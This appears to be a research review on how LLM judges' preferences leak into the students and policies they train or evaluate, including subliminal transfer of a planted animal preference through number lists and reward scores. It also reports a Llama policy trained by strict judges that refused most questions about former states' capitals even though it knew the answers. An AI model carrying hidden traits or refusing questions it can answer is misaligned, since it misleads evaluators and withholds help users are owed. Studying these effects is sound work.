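| Llama 3.3 | Gemini 1.5 | GPT-4o | −3.6 | −7.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 | +12.7 | +13.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 | Llama 3.3 | GPT-4o | +20.5 | +23.9 |

Gemini's extra credit averages 17.6 points, GPT-4o's averages 1.3, and Llama's is slightly negative. All the large scores in the main experiment involve Gemini, and on this evidence Gemini's own verdicts account for most of them. But the uninvolved judges also have preferences, so a difference of a few points in this table means little.

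Human votes on a small sample are consistent with these results. Li and colleagues had three annotators compare the Mistral students' answers to 100 AlpacaEval prompts and took the majority verdict. The figures are win rates for the first student named.

| Match | Humans | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 | Gemini 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's student against Gemini's | 53.0% | 58.4% | 49.4% | 40.2% |
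| GPT-4o's student against Llama's | 62.0% | 67.8% | 72.1% | 76.2% |
| Llama's student against Gemini's | 36.0% | 46.0% | 39.0% | 17.1% |

Gemini scored its own student 12.8 points higher than people did when the opponent was GPT-4o's student, and 18.9 points higher when it was Llama's. GPT-4o scored its own student 5 or 6 points higher than people did in each match. Llama scored its own student 10.1 points lower than people did in one match and 3.0 points higher in the other. Li and colleagues draw the same ranking from these votes, with Gemini the most biased and Llama the least.

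The second row is a reason for caution, because Gemini's verdict differed from the human one by 14.2 points even though neither student was trained on Gemini's text. Gemini may exaggerate any gap between two students, or it may score the writing style of Llama's student low. Either tendency would also help Gemini's student against Llama's, even if Gemini didn't favor its own student. The match against GPT-4o's student is better evidence of leakage, because people slightly preferred GPT-4o's student and Gemini preferred its own. With 100 prompts, however, the human figure of 53% has a margin of error of about 10 points either way.

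The first version of the paper offered another explanation for the near-zero pair, which was that GPT-4 models favor Llama's text and therefore also favor text from Llama's students. As evidence, Li and colleagues used older MT-Bench comparisons of Llama 2 with various other models, in which GPT-4 picked Llama 2 as the winner 79.5% of the time and people picked it 73.6% of the time. But people declared more ties, and counting each tie as half a win brings the figures to 80.4% and 78.0%, so the evidence is weak.

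Later runs with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a fourth teacher and judge suggest that leakage isn't specific to Gemini 1.5. The average score for the GPT-4o and Claude pair was 10.4% with Mistral students and 11.7% with Qwen students. The corresponding scores were 11.8% and 14.8% for Gemini and Claude, and −3.5% and 0.9% for Llama and Claude. The largest scores all involve Gemini, though, and Llama's pairs show an effect only when Gemini is the other judge.

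### When the teacher is a relative of the judge

The remaining experiments mostly use the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini, the Mistral pair with the highest average score. In one, the team varied how closely the judges were related to the teachers.

| Relation of teacher to judge | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 28.7% | 18.4% | 23.6% |
| Teacher learned from the judge, same prompts | 17.8% | 20.7% | 19.3% |
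| Teacher learned from the judge, different prompts | 18.3% | 26.3% | 22.3% |
| Same family, same series | 10.1% | 7.6% | 8.9% |
| Same family, older series | 3.3% | 2.2% | 2.8% |

In the second and third rows, the first Mistral students became teachers. They answered either the prompts they had trained on or new ones, and a fresh copy of Mistral learned from those answers. The new students had not trained on any text written by GPT-4o or Gemini, yet the scores stayed close to those of direct students, and on AlpacaEval they were higher. Open training sets often contain text from models that themselves learned from a commercial model, so a developer might pick a teacher from an unrelated company and still pass on the judge's habits.

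The last two rows use the original students with different judges. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which are closely related to the teachers, gave an average score of 8.9%, compared with 2.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro. Li and colleagues attribute the drop to differences in design and training data between model series.

Poor judging could produce the same drop. If both judges decide half of their comparisons effectively at random, the swing between them halves, whether or not they are related to the models they score. GPT-3.5 may well have judged this way, since Zheng and colleagues had found that padded answers fooled it about ten times as often as they fooled GPT-4. The 2.8% is therefore not enough to conclude that an older relative is a safe judge. A newer relative was not safe in a later run, when the team used Gemini 2.0 as the judge after Google retired Gemini 1.5, and the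 score with GPT-4o was still 17.5%.

### How much text it takes, and which students and questions

Most real training sets mix text from several sources. To reproduce this, the team trained students on sets of 30,000 examples in which the teacher's answers made up 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 100% of the total. The rest came either from human-written collections or from many other models' answers. In both kinds of mixture, the leakage score rose with the teacher's share, with no threshold below which it vanished. These students all learned by imitation. Training on a judge's preferences with DPO gave a much lower score, 5.2%.

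The evidence on student size changed between versions of the paper. Li and colleagues first tested only two base models, and the larger one had the higher scores, so they concluded that bigger students absorb more of the teacher's preferences. They later tested 13 sizes from three model series, again with GPT-4o and Gemini, and larger students tended to have lower scores.

| Series | Smallest student | Largest student |
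|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 26.8% (1B) | 23.4% (8B) |
| Qwen 2.5 | 31.1% (0.5B) | 27.9% (14B) |
| Qwen 3 | 31.8% (0.6B) | 25.6% (14B) |

The decline is uneven, since the highest score, 35.4%, belongs to the 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5. Li and colleagues suggest that small models can learn only the features that recur throughout the data, such as format. Two small students may also both get the substance wrong, which leaves the judge little except style to choose by. The narrow range of scores is more striking than the trend, with all 13 students between 23% and 36%. The choice of judges and teachers made far more difference than the choice of student.

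GPT-4o also sorted the benchmark questions by subject. Mathematics had the lowest score, at 7.7%, and programming the highest, at 31.4%. Business, daily life and science were all around 17%, and writing was at 21.0%. Li and colleagues attribute these differences to how subjective the questions are. That explanation fits mathematics and writing, but it fits programming less well, because code can be tested by running it. On these benchmarks, however, the judge only reads the program and the explanation around it, which leaves a lot of room for taste in comments, naming and layout. Scores varied less with the reasons judges gave for their verdicts, staying between 27.9% and 32.4% whether a judge cited completeness, creativity or fairness.

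### The judges don't recognize their students

Li and colleagues tested whether judges can recognize answers from their students, the models trained on data the judges had produced. They first showed each judge one answer and asked whether it came from one of its students. In a second test, they asked which of two answers came from a student.

| Judge | One answer | Choice of two |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 41.0% | 52.0% |
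| Gemini 1.5 | 53.2% | 44.2% |
| Llama 3.3 | 41.8% | 29.8% |

None of the judges did meaningfully better than the 50% expected from guessing between two answers. Gemini, which favored its own students most, picked them out slightly less than half the time. Llama's 29.8% is low enough to suggest that it could tell the answers apart but usually claimed the wrong one. People rated Llama's student below both of the others, which fits the finding by St. Amand and colleagues that models tend to claim whichever text they rate as better.

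A trained classifier can tell the three students' answers apart. The team fine-tuned BERT, a small language model from 2018, on 80% of the answers, and it identified the right student for 82.4% of the rest, where guessing would give 33%. The teachers evidently caused detectable differences in their students' answers, and a judge can respond to such differences without being able to identify their source. The familiarity explanation predicts this, though the team did not measure how predictable the answers were to each judge.

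A Qwen model rewrote the student models' answers to neutralize their style, format or wording while keeping the content.

| Answers | GPT and Gemini | GPT and Llama | Llama and Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 17.5% | 2.3% | 18.8% |
| Style neutralized | 9.0% | 3.3% | 14.6% |
| Format neutralized | 9.8% | 1.9% | 14.5% |
| Wording neutralized | 11.2% | 2.4% | 18.2% |

Each rewrite substantially reduced the score for the GPT and Gemini pair, and changing the style cut it by about half. The score for the Llama and Gemini pair fell by less than a quarter. Perhaps those judges disagree more about content, or perhaps neutralizing one feature at a time leaves enough of the others to keep the score up.

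When a single model rewrites both answers, they become more alike in every respect, and some real differences in quality may disappear. Judges would then find the choice harder and their verdicts would drift toward 50%, which would shrink the swing even if style had no special role. The experiment lacks a control rewrite that changes the text just as much but keeps each student's style, which would show how much of the drop comes from the harder choice.

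### Three Vicuna models on a leaderboard

Li and colleagues also looked for leakage on a public leaderboard by comparing models' ranks on AlpacaEval 2.0 with their ranks in the human votes of LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena). Three sizes of Vicuna, an open model trained on text from GPT models, ranked an average of 1.33 places higher on AlpacaEval than on LMArena. AlpacaEval's judge, a preview version of GPT-4 Turbo, ranked one place higher. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that leakage distorts real leaderboards even more than self-preference does.

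But 1.33 places is well within the ordinary disagreement between two leaderboards. The two have 41 models in common. The rank correlation $\rho$ between two orderings of $n$ models depends on how many places $d$ each model moves:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

Dubois and colleagues reported $\rho = 0.98$ for the length-controlled version of AlpacaEval. With 41 models, that correlation gives a mean $d^2$ of 5.6, so a typical model moves by about 2.4 places. By chance alone, the average shift of three randomly picked models would typically be about 1.4 places up or down. The comparison with self-preference is even weaker because it uses only one model, whose win rate on AlpacaEval is fixed at 50%.

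A better test would need many more student models with known teachers, but Li and colleagues point out that developers rarely disclose which models generated their training data. The case for leakage therefore depends on the controlled experiments, where the teacher is known.

### Tests and uses with newer models

Those experiments used teachers and judges from 2024. The closest to a replication with current models is *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, in which DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) built an AI coach for dental hygiene students. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote all 4,000 training and test examples. The researchers trained two small models, Granite-4.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, on 1,000, 2,000 or 3,800 of these examples, and five judges scored the models' answers to 200 held-out scenarios. One judge, Claude Sonnet 5.5, was from the same family as the teacher.

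Both students learned from Claude, so the team couldn't compare them with another model's student. They instead tested whether the scores Claude gave the students rose relative to GPT-6.1 Sol's as the students learned from more of Claude's text. The results were mixed. On correctness, scored from 0 to 1, Claude's margin over GPT grew from 0.059 to 0.168 for the Qwen student but shrank from 0.200 to 0.148 for the Granite student. Across seven qualities and two students, three of the 14 changes were significant in the direction that leakage predicts and six in the opposite direction. No quality showed the predicted change in both students. DeShong and colleagues conclude that the evidence doesn't support a bias toward Claude's students.

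This is a fair reading, but the test could easily have missed a bias. A thousand examples may be enough for a student to pick up its teacher's style, in which case the bias would already be at full strength in the smallest condition and could not grow with more data. Other things also changed with the amount of data. Of the full-size Qwen student's 200 answers, 11 hit the length limit, most after running on into repeated or unrelated text, and Claude marked such answers down for instruction following much more than GPT did. The judges also scored one answer at a time, a format in which Pombal and colleagues found less self-preference than in pairwise comparisons.

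The scores show no obvious leniency. Claude gave both full-size students lower marks for faithfulness than any of the other four judges did, and it was stricter on correctness than Gemma, which is unrelated to the teacher and both students. But a strict judge can still favor students trained on a related model's text over other students. A third student, trained on text from another company's model, would have allowed a check for this, as would grades from dental hygiene experts, which the study doesn't have yet.

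Other researchers have treated leakage as established and designed their experiments to avoid it. *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026), a study of very small student models that process news articles, used three judges from outside the teacher's and student's model families. The judges graded against the original article rather than the teacher's answer, because grading against the teacher's answer would reward a student for mimicking its teacher. *Mitigating Preference Leakage via Strict Estimator Separation for Normative Generative Ranking* (2026) used one judge to label the training data and a different one to evaluate the result. It calls this set-up "leakage-free" but notes that the term covers only the experiment, not what the models had read in pre-training.

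Any judge chosen for being unrelated to the teacher may still have a hidden link to it, and comparing their outputs won't necessarily reveal that link. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) points out that two models may agree because each reasoned its way to the same answer, because both had seen the benchmark, or because they inherited the same habits from a common source, and that agreement alone doesn't show which.

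## How a judge's preferences pass into a policy through labels and scores

In RLAIF, the policy often writes all the candidate answers, and the judge only ranks or scores them. Unlike a student model trained on its teacher's answers, the policy then has no text from the judge to imitate, but training can still move it toward the judge's preferences. Training makes the higher-ranked answers more likely, along with any feature that is more common in them, whatever the judge's reason for the ranking.

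### How a score becomes a habit

Suppose a policy writes eight equally good answers to one question, four of them with a bulleted list. The critic gives those four an 8 and the others a 7. GRPO standardizes the scores within the group, which gives each answer an *advantage* of +1 if it has a list and −1 if not, so the update makes lists more likely. If the critic had given scores of 7.1 and 7.0, the advantages would have been the same. A slight but consistent preference therefore affects the update as much as a strong one when nothing else separates the answers.

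Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, approximate the effect of one small update on a habit $B$ of the policy as

$$\Delta B \approx \eta \sum_i A_i k_i.$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $A_i$ is the advantage of answer $i$, and $k_i$ measures how much the habit grows when the policy becomes slightly more likely to write that answer. Advantages within a group sum to zero, so the habit grows only if higher-scoring answers tend to have a higher $k$. If the habit is using lists, answers with lists have a higher $k$. But an answer can also have a high $k$ without showing the habit, because changing a network's weights to make one text more likely also changes the probability of many others.

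DPO can turn a judge's slight preference into a much stronger one in the policy. Suppose a judge picks the longer of two otherwise equal answers 60% of the time, close to the 60.1% preference for verbose answers that *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reports for reward models and judges. Under DPO, this corresponds to a reward gap of $\log(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$. Fitting such labels as well as possible multiplies the policy's odds of writing the longer answer by $e^{0.41/\beta}$, or about 58 when $\beta = 0.1$, so a policy that wrote the longer answer half the time would write it 98% of the time. Training usually stops well short of this optimum but moves the policy toward it.

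### Critics trained on a stronger model's verdicts

GPT-4 is expensive to run as a judge, so developers often train a smaller open model to imitate its verdicts. In *Assistant-Guided Mitigation of Teacher Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether the smaller model inherits GPT-4's bias toward its own answers, which they call *teacher preference bias*. They fine-tuned one version of Mistral-7B on GPT-4's verdicts and written explanations for pairs of answers, and another on GPT-3.5 Turbo's verdicts and explanations for the same pairs.

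The main test paired good answers from other models with bad ones from GPT-4, which was prompted to write misleading, incomplete or off-topic text. The table shows how often each version of Mistral chose the good answer.

| Training set | Pairs kept | Taught by GPT-3.5 | Taught by GPT-4 | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoJ-pairwise | all | 26.9% | 18.2% | 8.7 |
| AutoJ-pairwise | same verdict from both | 23.0% | 18.0% | 5.0 |
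| Preference Collection | all | 31.4% | 25.3% | 6.1 |
| Preference Collection | same verdict from both | 32.0% | 24.7% | 7.3 |

The judge trained by GPT-4 did worse in every row, even though it agreed with people slightly more often on ordinary comparisons. Without this training, Mistral chose the good answer 32.2% of the time.

Liu and colleagues then kept only the pairs on which GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 had given the same verdict, so the two judges' training data differed only in the explanations. The gap shrank on one training set and grew on the other. Explanations alone can therefore pass on the bias, and it is unclear how much the verdicts add. This limits what can be concluded from the experiment about RLAIF, where reward models usually learn from labels without explanations.

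The test also can't distinguish a preference for GPT-4's text from a preference for polished text in general, because GPT-4 wrote every bad answer. A judge that had learned to reward depth and vivid detail would overrate such answers whoever wrote them. Equally polished bad answers from another model would have been a useful control.

Very few labels are enough to make a reward model favor a visible feature. In *From Lists to Emojis* (2024), a reward model preferred answers with lists 51% of the time. Adding pairs that favored lists, which made up 0.7% of the training data, raised this to 77.5%.

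A reward model's preferences also come from the language model it starts from. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) describe two reward models that one developer trained on the same preference data. When scoring one-word answers to a prompt asking for the greatest thing ever, the model built on Gemma gave its highest scores to variants of "Love", and the one built on Llama to variants of "Freedom". In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) found that reward models rank text from their own base model or closely related models slightly higher than other reward models do.

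These preferences are usually weak. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) measured how much more predictable an answer was to one language model than to a panel of others, and correlated this with the rewards from five reward models. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in absolute value, though they reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some language models. They did not train a policy on these rewards, so the effect on a trained policy is unknown.

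A reward model closely related to the policy can also help it for reasons unrelated to preferences. Malik and colleagues trained the open model Tulu 3 8B with various reward models and tested it on nine tasks. Good reward models built on Tulu itself raised its average score from 54.1 to between 59.5 and 60.7. Three others, built on a chat model that shares Tulu's base model, raised it only to between 54.5 and 56.4, although they scored higher on the reward-model benchmark.

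### A liking for cats, sent through number lists

The preferences described so far are for features a reader can see in the answers. Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, tested whether labels can also pass on a preference that the answers never mention. Their policy, Qwen 2.5 7B, wrote five continuations of a short list of numbers. The judge was a second copy of the model, with a system prompt telling it that it loved cats, lions or pandas. The researchers measured how much more probable each continuation was with this prompt than with a neutral one. They labeled the continuation with the largest increase as preferred and the one with the smallest as rejected.

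They then trained one policy on these labels and another on the same labels reversed, and asked both to pick a favorite from five animals. The table shows the gap between the two policies' preferences for the judge's animal, apparently in percentage points of answer probability. In the SFT runs, the policy imitated the preferred list, or the rejected one when the labels were reversed. For the second round, the trained policies wrote new lists and the judge labeled them.

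| Animal | SFT, round 1 | SFT, round 2 | DPO, round 1 | DPO, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1.22 | 1.92 | 13.34 | 8.24 |
| Lion | 2.26 | 3.72 | 13.24 | 9.58 |
| Panda | 1.35 | 1.92 | 1.36 | 0.18 |

DPO had a much larger effect than SFT for cats and lions. The transfer strengthened over repeated rounds only with SFT, though the abstract states this as a general result. With DPO, the gap shrank for all three animals. The paper's margins of error match a sample of 50 question wordings, so they don't cover differences between training runs, which could be large.

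The judge's scores determined which two of the five lists to use as the best and the worst. There are 20 ways to choose them, so each prompt could carry up to 4.3 bits. Magistrali and colleagues describe each label as a single bit because it records only which of the two lists is better, but this leaves out how the two were chosen. Subtracting the neutral scores isolated the effect of the animal prompt, which an ordinary critic's verdict wouldn't do.

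Plain verdicts did not reliably pass on the judge's preference in a more realistic version, where the policy wrote two lists and the judge named the one it preferred. If the preference had passed through, then on most questions the policy with normal labels should have favored the judge's animal more than the policy with reversed labels did. With the system-prompted judge, this happened on 0% of questions for cats, 12% for lions and 34% for pandas, all in the wrong direction. With a judge that was also fine-tuned to like the animal, the figures were 2%, 84% and 62%.

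### The same question in reinforcement learning

Kim and Choi ran a larger test with GRPO. Their policies, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3 1.7B, wrote lists of invented words or of numbers like 3.47. The judge was a copy of the policy with a preference for one animal, produced by either a system prompt or fine-tuning. Each list's reward was the log-probability the judge assigned to it. Each run was paired with another that had the same starting weights and prompts but a judge that preferred a different animal. After 80 updates, Kim and Choi measured how far the paired policies' preferences between the two animals had moved apart.

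The experiment had 48 conditions, which combined two policies, two kinds of judge, two kinds of list and six pairs of animals. The researchers excluded two conditions because the untrained policy broke the list rules too often. They found a shift toward the judge's animal in 17 of the remaining 46, at a 5% false-discovery rate, so about one in 20 such findings should be false. One more condition narrowly missed that threshold.

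The shifts were very small. Across these 18 conditions, the ratio between the probabilities of the two animals' names differed between the twins by a factor of about 1.07 on average, with a range of 1.02 to 1.18. At that average, if one twin gave both names equal probability, the other would split them about 51.7 to 48.3.

The researchers also split the reward into the part that both judges shared and the part on which they differed. In two conditions, they removed only the second part. The policies changed as much as before, but the transfer disappeared, which is strong evidence that the judge's animal preference caused the transfer.

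Kim and Choi explain the results with four stages, each of which can fail:

- **Emission.** The judge's liking has to affect its scores for these lists. With invented words, judges gave higher scores to strings that shared letters with their animal's name. With numbers, each animal prompt made the judge lean toward larger or smaller ones.
- **Absorption.** The lists with higher scores must be ones that also raise the animal's probability when the policy learns to write them. In the formula for $\Delta B$, they need a high $k$. Whether they have one is largely an accident of the policy's weights.
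- **Transfer.** The small pushes have to add up over training. The policy keeps changing, so a list that raised the animal's probability early on may later lower it.
- **Behavior.** The shift has to reach the word the policy would actually say. In one condition with sloths and lemurs, the preference moved twice as far as in a similar one with warblers and slugs. It didn't reach the capitalized singular name that begins a direct answer, and the policy's choices stayed the same.

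The researchers sampled answers in twelve conditions and found that animal choices shifted in only two, by less than one percentage point each. After correction for the number of conditions tested, even the clearer of the two shifts could easily be due to chance.

Scores from a judge in the other model family still reflected its preference, but the researchers detected no transfer to the policy in any condition. They also found none with 8-billion-parameter judges, including those from the policy's own family. These judges favored different lists from the ones that moved the policy's preference. This kind of transfer seems to require a much closer relationship between judge and policy than belonging to the same model family, although the researchers could have missed a weaker effect.

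The reward in these experiments also measures familiarity, so the experiments show what happens when a critic rewards predictable text. The judge's scores correlated at 0.98 or higher with the policy's own probabilities for the lists. Most of the reward therefore pushed the policy toward its own most typical outputs, and the animal accounted for only 0.4% to 4% of the judges' total effect. A critic that gives written verdicts might behave differently.

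In twelve more conditions, Kim and Choi replaced the judges' preferences for animals with preferences for rude, harsh or persuasive answers. The effects were similarly small. At the end of training, four policies had moved toward the judge's preference and two had moved away from it. The choices implied by the policies' answer probabilities shifted by at most one percentage point.

### What a policy learns from an ordinary judge

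In most of their experiments, Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, used judges with no planted preference. In 814 runs, they trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B with GRPO to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". An answer earned 1 if the judge accepted it and 0 if not, while "I don't know" earned 0.5. With lenient judges, the policy learned to answer everything, so they also raised each judge's threshold until it accepted only 35% of the untrained policy's answers.

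The strict judges often rejected correct answers about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. Before training, Llama knew 187 of 270 such capitals that never appeared in the training questions. After training with judges from four other developers, it refused to give 89% to 98% of them, but only 1% to 6% of the capitals of present-day countries. General strictness explains part of this. Training Llama with an answer key and random rejections instead of a judge made it refuse equally often overall, and it refused to give 50% of the former-state capitals.

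Llama could still produce the answers. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", it gave the right capital for 95% of the questions it had refused to answer.

Changing a few verdicts was enough to change how often Llama refused questions about the capitals of former states. The 750 training questions included only 12 about these capitals that Llama answered correctly. The researchers copied one judge's rejections and changed only the verdicts on those 12 answers. After training, Llama refused 31% of questions about unseen capitals when none of the 12 answers were rejected, 85% when four were, and 97% when all were. In a more lenient version, changing all 12 verdicts raised refusals from 5% to 90%.

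The policy also exaggerated the difference in how its judge treated two kinds of question. One judge, OLMo, rejected 84% of Llama's correct answers about former states and 46% of those about present-day ones. The policy trained with this judge refused to answer 89% of questions about former states and 5% of those about present-day ones. A majority vote of five judges didn't solve the problem, because the judges tended to reject the same answers.

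Verdicts on individual facts had little effect beyond the training questions. One test used an arbitrary rule with no pattern to choose which wrong answers to reward. After training, 83% to 85% of the policy's wrong answers on training questions fit that rule, but only 35% to 36% did on new questions, the rate expected by chance. Correct knowledge didn't carry over to new questions much either. Training with an answer key or a much stronger judge corrected only about one more answer per hundred new questions than training without such knowledge.

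Preferences about the form of an answer did carry over. When the grader rewarded long answers, the policy gave longer answers to new questions in all eight runs. This result is probably the most relevant to chat benchmarks, where a model can vary length and layout on every prompt. However, apart from one test on refusing requests, Yue and Vance studied only short factual answers, and that test didn't settle whether blind spots also spread in refusals.

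### From an inherited taste to a win rate

In a pipeline like Zephyr's, where GPT-4 is the critic and the policy is a Mistral model, the judge's ordinary preferences are a more plausible concern than hidden ones. Llama learned the doubts of judges built by four other developers, whereas Kim and Choi detected hidden transfer only when the judge and policy were versions of the same model.

None of these experiments had the critic compare the finished policy's answers with a rival's, so they don't show how much an inherited taste raises a win rate. A simple model gives an idea of the possible size. Suppose that, when two answers are equally good and only one has a certain feature, the judge picks the one with the feature with probability $p$. If training raises the share of the policy's answers with that feature from $q_0$ to $q_1$, and the rival's answers stay the same, the win rate rises by

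$$\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)(q_1 - q_0).$$

With $p = 0.6$ and a rise from 50% to 98%, the policy gains 4.8 points without writing better answers. A rise from 50% to 51.7%, the average size of the shift in the animal experiments, would add less than 0.2 points.

A policy can also lower its score from the judge by taking an inherited preference too far. Llama refused to answer 62% to 95% of the questions about capitals of former states for which its own judge would have accepted the answer. Each refusal scored 0.5, while the answer would have scored 1, so the policy did worse on those questions by the judge's standard than it had before training.

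In preference leakage experiments by Li, Sun and colleagues, which measured win rates, training on preference labels with DPO produced much less leakage than imitating a teacher model's answers. This suggests that labels pass on less of a judge's preferences than text does, at least after one round of training.

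## How much overlap inflates reported gains from preference optimization and RLAIF

Papers on preference optimization and RLAIF usually report how much a policy's win rate rose during training, as scored by one judge. If that judge is related to the policy's teacher or critic, part of the rise may come from bias. But if the bias was equally large before training, the measured gain can still be accurate, even when the judge heavily favors the policy.

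### Only growing bias counts

A judge's error has two parts: its general strictness toward any challenger, and the extra credit $b_J$ that judge $J$ gives this particular policy. Strictness is the same before and after training, so it drops out of the reported gain:

$$\Delta W_J = \Delta H + \Delta b_J.$$

Here $\Delta W_J$ is the rise in win rate measured with the judge, $\Delta H$ is the rise that people would report, and $\Delta b_J$ is the increase in the extra credit the judge gives.

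A second evaluator makes it possible to estimate that growth. Suppose a judge related to the critic scores the policy at 30% before training and 45% after, while an unrelated judge scores it at 32% and 42%. The measured gain is 15 points with the related judge and 10 with the unrelated one. The true improvement is the same for both, so the 5-point difference is $\Delta b$ for the related judge minus $\Delta b$ for the unrelated one. Up to a third of the related judge's reported gain may therefore come from overlap.

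That estimate assumes that the unrelated judge's bias stayed constant. If both judges favor bulleted lists and training added more of them, the unrelated judge's 10 points are inflated too, and the 5-point estimate is too low. The estimate also assumes that the two judges are equally good at detecting improvement. A judge that picked at random on a third of the prompts would report a true 15-point gain as 10 points, even with no favoritism. It would also have put the untrained policy nearer 37% than 32%, so the starting scores offer a rough check. The estimate is also subject to sampling error. With AlpacaEval's 805 prompts, the 5-point difference has a standard error of up to 3.4 points, although it would be smaller if the judges tended to agree on individual prompts.

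### When the judge also wrote the rival's answers

On AlpacaEval 2.0, GPT-4 Turbo's self-preference works against the policy, because the judge also wrote the answers the policy is compared against. *ComPO* (2025), which adds a training stage after DPO and uses policies trained on UltraFeedback, is a typical case.

A constant bias against the policy can make its gain look too small. Suppose human raters would give the policy a win rate of 30% against the judge's own text before training and 45% after, and the judge's self-preference lowers the policy's log-odds of winning by 0.5 both times. The measured win rates are then 20.6% and 33.2%, a gain of 12.5 points instead of 15. The bias doesn't cancel when the two rates are subtracted, because a fixed shift in log-odds changes a win rate more when the rate is near 50%.

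But training may also remove the handicap, because a policy that learns to write like GPT-4 Turbo cancels any advantage the rival had from sounding familiar to the judge. If the handicap disappears entirely, the reported win rate rises from 20.6% to 45%, a gain of 24.4 points. Self-preference can therefore shrink or inflate a gain on AlpacaEval, depending on whether the policy's writing moved toward the judge's.

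### Labels leave a smaller mark than text

Li and colleagues compared three ways of exposing Mistral-7B to GPT-4o or Gemini 1.5, then had both GPT-4o and Gemini judge the results. In the first, Mistral learned to imitate answers from GPT-4o or Gemini. In the second, a Mistral fine-tuned on human-written instruction data wrote two answers to each prompt, GPT-4o or Gemini chose the better one, and Mistral trained on those choices with DPO. In the third, Mistral saw four answers from GPT-4o or Gemini as examples in its prompt, without training on either model's output.

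| Exposure to the judge | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Average leakage score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating its answers (SFT) | 28.7% | 18.4% | 23.6% |
| Training on its labels (DPO) | 7.7% | 2.7% | 5.2% |
| Seeing four of its answers as examples | −4.2% | −1.1% | −2.7% |

The −2.7% is probably noise, because it would be odd for examples of a judge's own writing to lower the score that judge gives a policy. It therefore gives a rough indication of how large the noise is. The result for labels on Arena-Hard is clearly larger than that, but the one on AlpacaEval is barely larger.

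When there are no ties, the preference leakage score is at least as large as the change in win rate between the two judges, in points, and that change is the sum of both judges' errors. So on AlpacaEval, learning from labels inflated the win rate by at most 2.7 points for the two judges together, or about 1.4 each if they were equally biased. On Arena-Hard the figures are 7.7 and 3.9, which are probably too high because ties magnify the score there.

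As with imitation, the score misses any preference that the two judges share, such as one for long answers. A paper comparing a trained policy with its untrained version would still count the extra length as improvement. The experiment also doesn't adjust for how much each method changed the policy. A policy that has barely changed can't have absorbed much bias, so a fairer comparison would divide the leakage by the accompanying improvement.

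Labels could also carry preferences that have no visible connection to the answers, but when Kim and Choi passed on hidden traits through a judge's scores, the traits were far too weak to noticeably change a win rate.

### Did imitation really match AI feedback?

The difference between text and labels matters for one of the best-known criticisms of RLAIF. In 2024, Sharma and colleagues asked whether a strong model is more useful as a critic or as a teacher. They used about 46,000 prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of user conversations with GPT-3.5, to train a range of open models in three ways:

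- One version imitated GPT-3.5's answers to all the prompts.
- Another imitated GPT-3.5 on 10% of the prompts and then trained with DPO on labels from GPT-4 or Claude for the other 90%.
- The last imitated answers that GPT-4 or Claude had written to all the prompts.

In all of Sharma and colleagues' experiments, the critic was also the evaluator. It gave models trained with AI feedback win rates more than 10 points higher than models trained to imitate GPT-3.5, except for Llama 7B with GPT-4 as critic, which gained much less. But training on the critic's own answers worked as well or better for every base model. When the first stage of the RLAIF pipeline also used GPT-4's answers instead of GPT-3.5's, the DPO stage added almost nothing. Sharma and colleagues concluded that AI feedback had mostly compensated for a weak teacher model.

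Preference leakage could have favored imitation in this comparison. GPT-4 was scoring one policy trained on its text and another trained mainly on its labels, and in Li and colleagues' experiment, training on text produced over four times as much leakage as training on labels. Compared with human votes, GPT-4o overrated its own student models by 5 or 6 points. If GPT-4 did the same here, human readers might prefer the policy trained with AI feedback by several points, even though GPT-4 scored the two about equally.

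The tilt may be smaller than that, because the RLAIF policies also learned from model-written text. Each preference pair contained one answer from the teacher and one from the policy, a pairing the team chose because it gave better results. Whenever GPT-4 preferred the teacher's answer, DPO pushed the policy toward the writing of GPT-3.5, a relative of the judge. The runs with Claude avoid this complication but still have the tilt. Claude compared models trained on its own text with policies trained on text from GPT-3.5, so any leakage would have favored imitation even more.

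Another explanation does not require a biased judge. Sharma and colleagues simulated a task with 100 possible actions, where the teacher's choices ranked around the 80th percentile and the student's around the 40th. Feedback on the student's choices helped, but copying the teacher worked better because the student rarely tried anything as good as the teacher's typical choice. Real policies may face the same limit when they learn from comparisons of their own weak answers.

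The team trained Llama 7B on preference pairs containing Mistral 7B's answers instead of its own, and its win rate rose only from 45.0% to 47.6%. Mistral reached 68.5% on Llama's pairs and 71.1% on its own. If the gains from GPT-4's labels came mostly from learning habits that GPT-4 favors, a weak model should have been able to learn them too. Mistral's much larger gain suggests that ability played a large part, though Llama may just have learned less of everything, including those habits.

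Sharma and colleagues note that the gains varied between evaluators, but both evaluators, GPT-4 and Claude, were also the critics in the runs they scored. An evaluator unrelated to any of the training text would have helped show whether this overlap inflated the gains.

### A match in format instead of model

An evaluation can favor a policy even if the evaluator is unrelated to the critic. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) had GPT-3.5 Turbo rate individual answers by Alpaca-7B, an early open chat model, from 1 to 7 and also compare answers in pairs. The preferences implied by the ratings contradicted the direct comparisons about 60% of the time, and human annotators were just as inconsistent.

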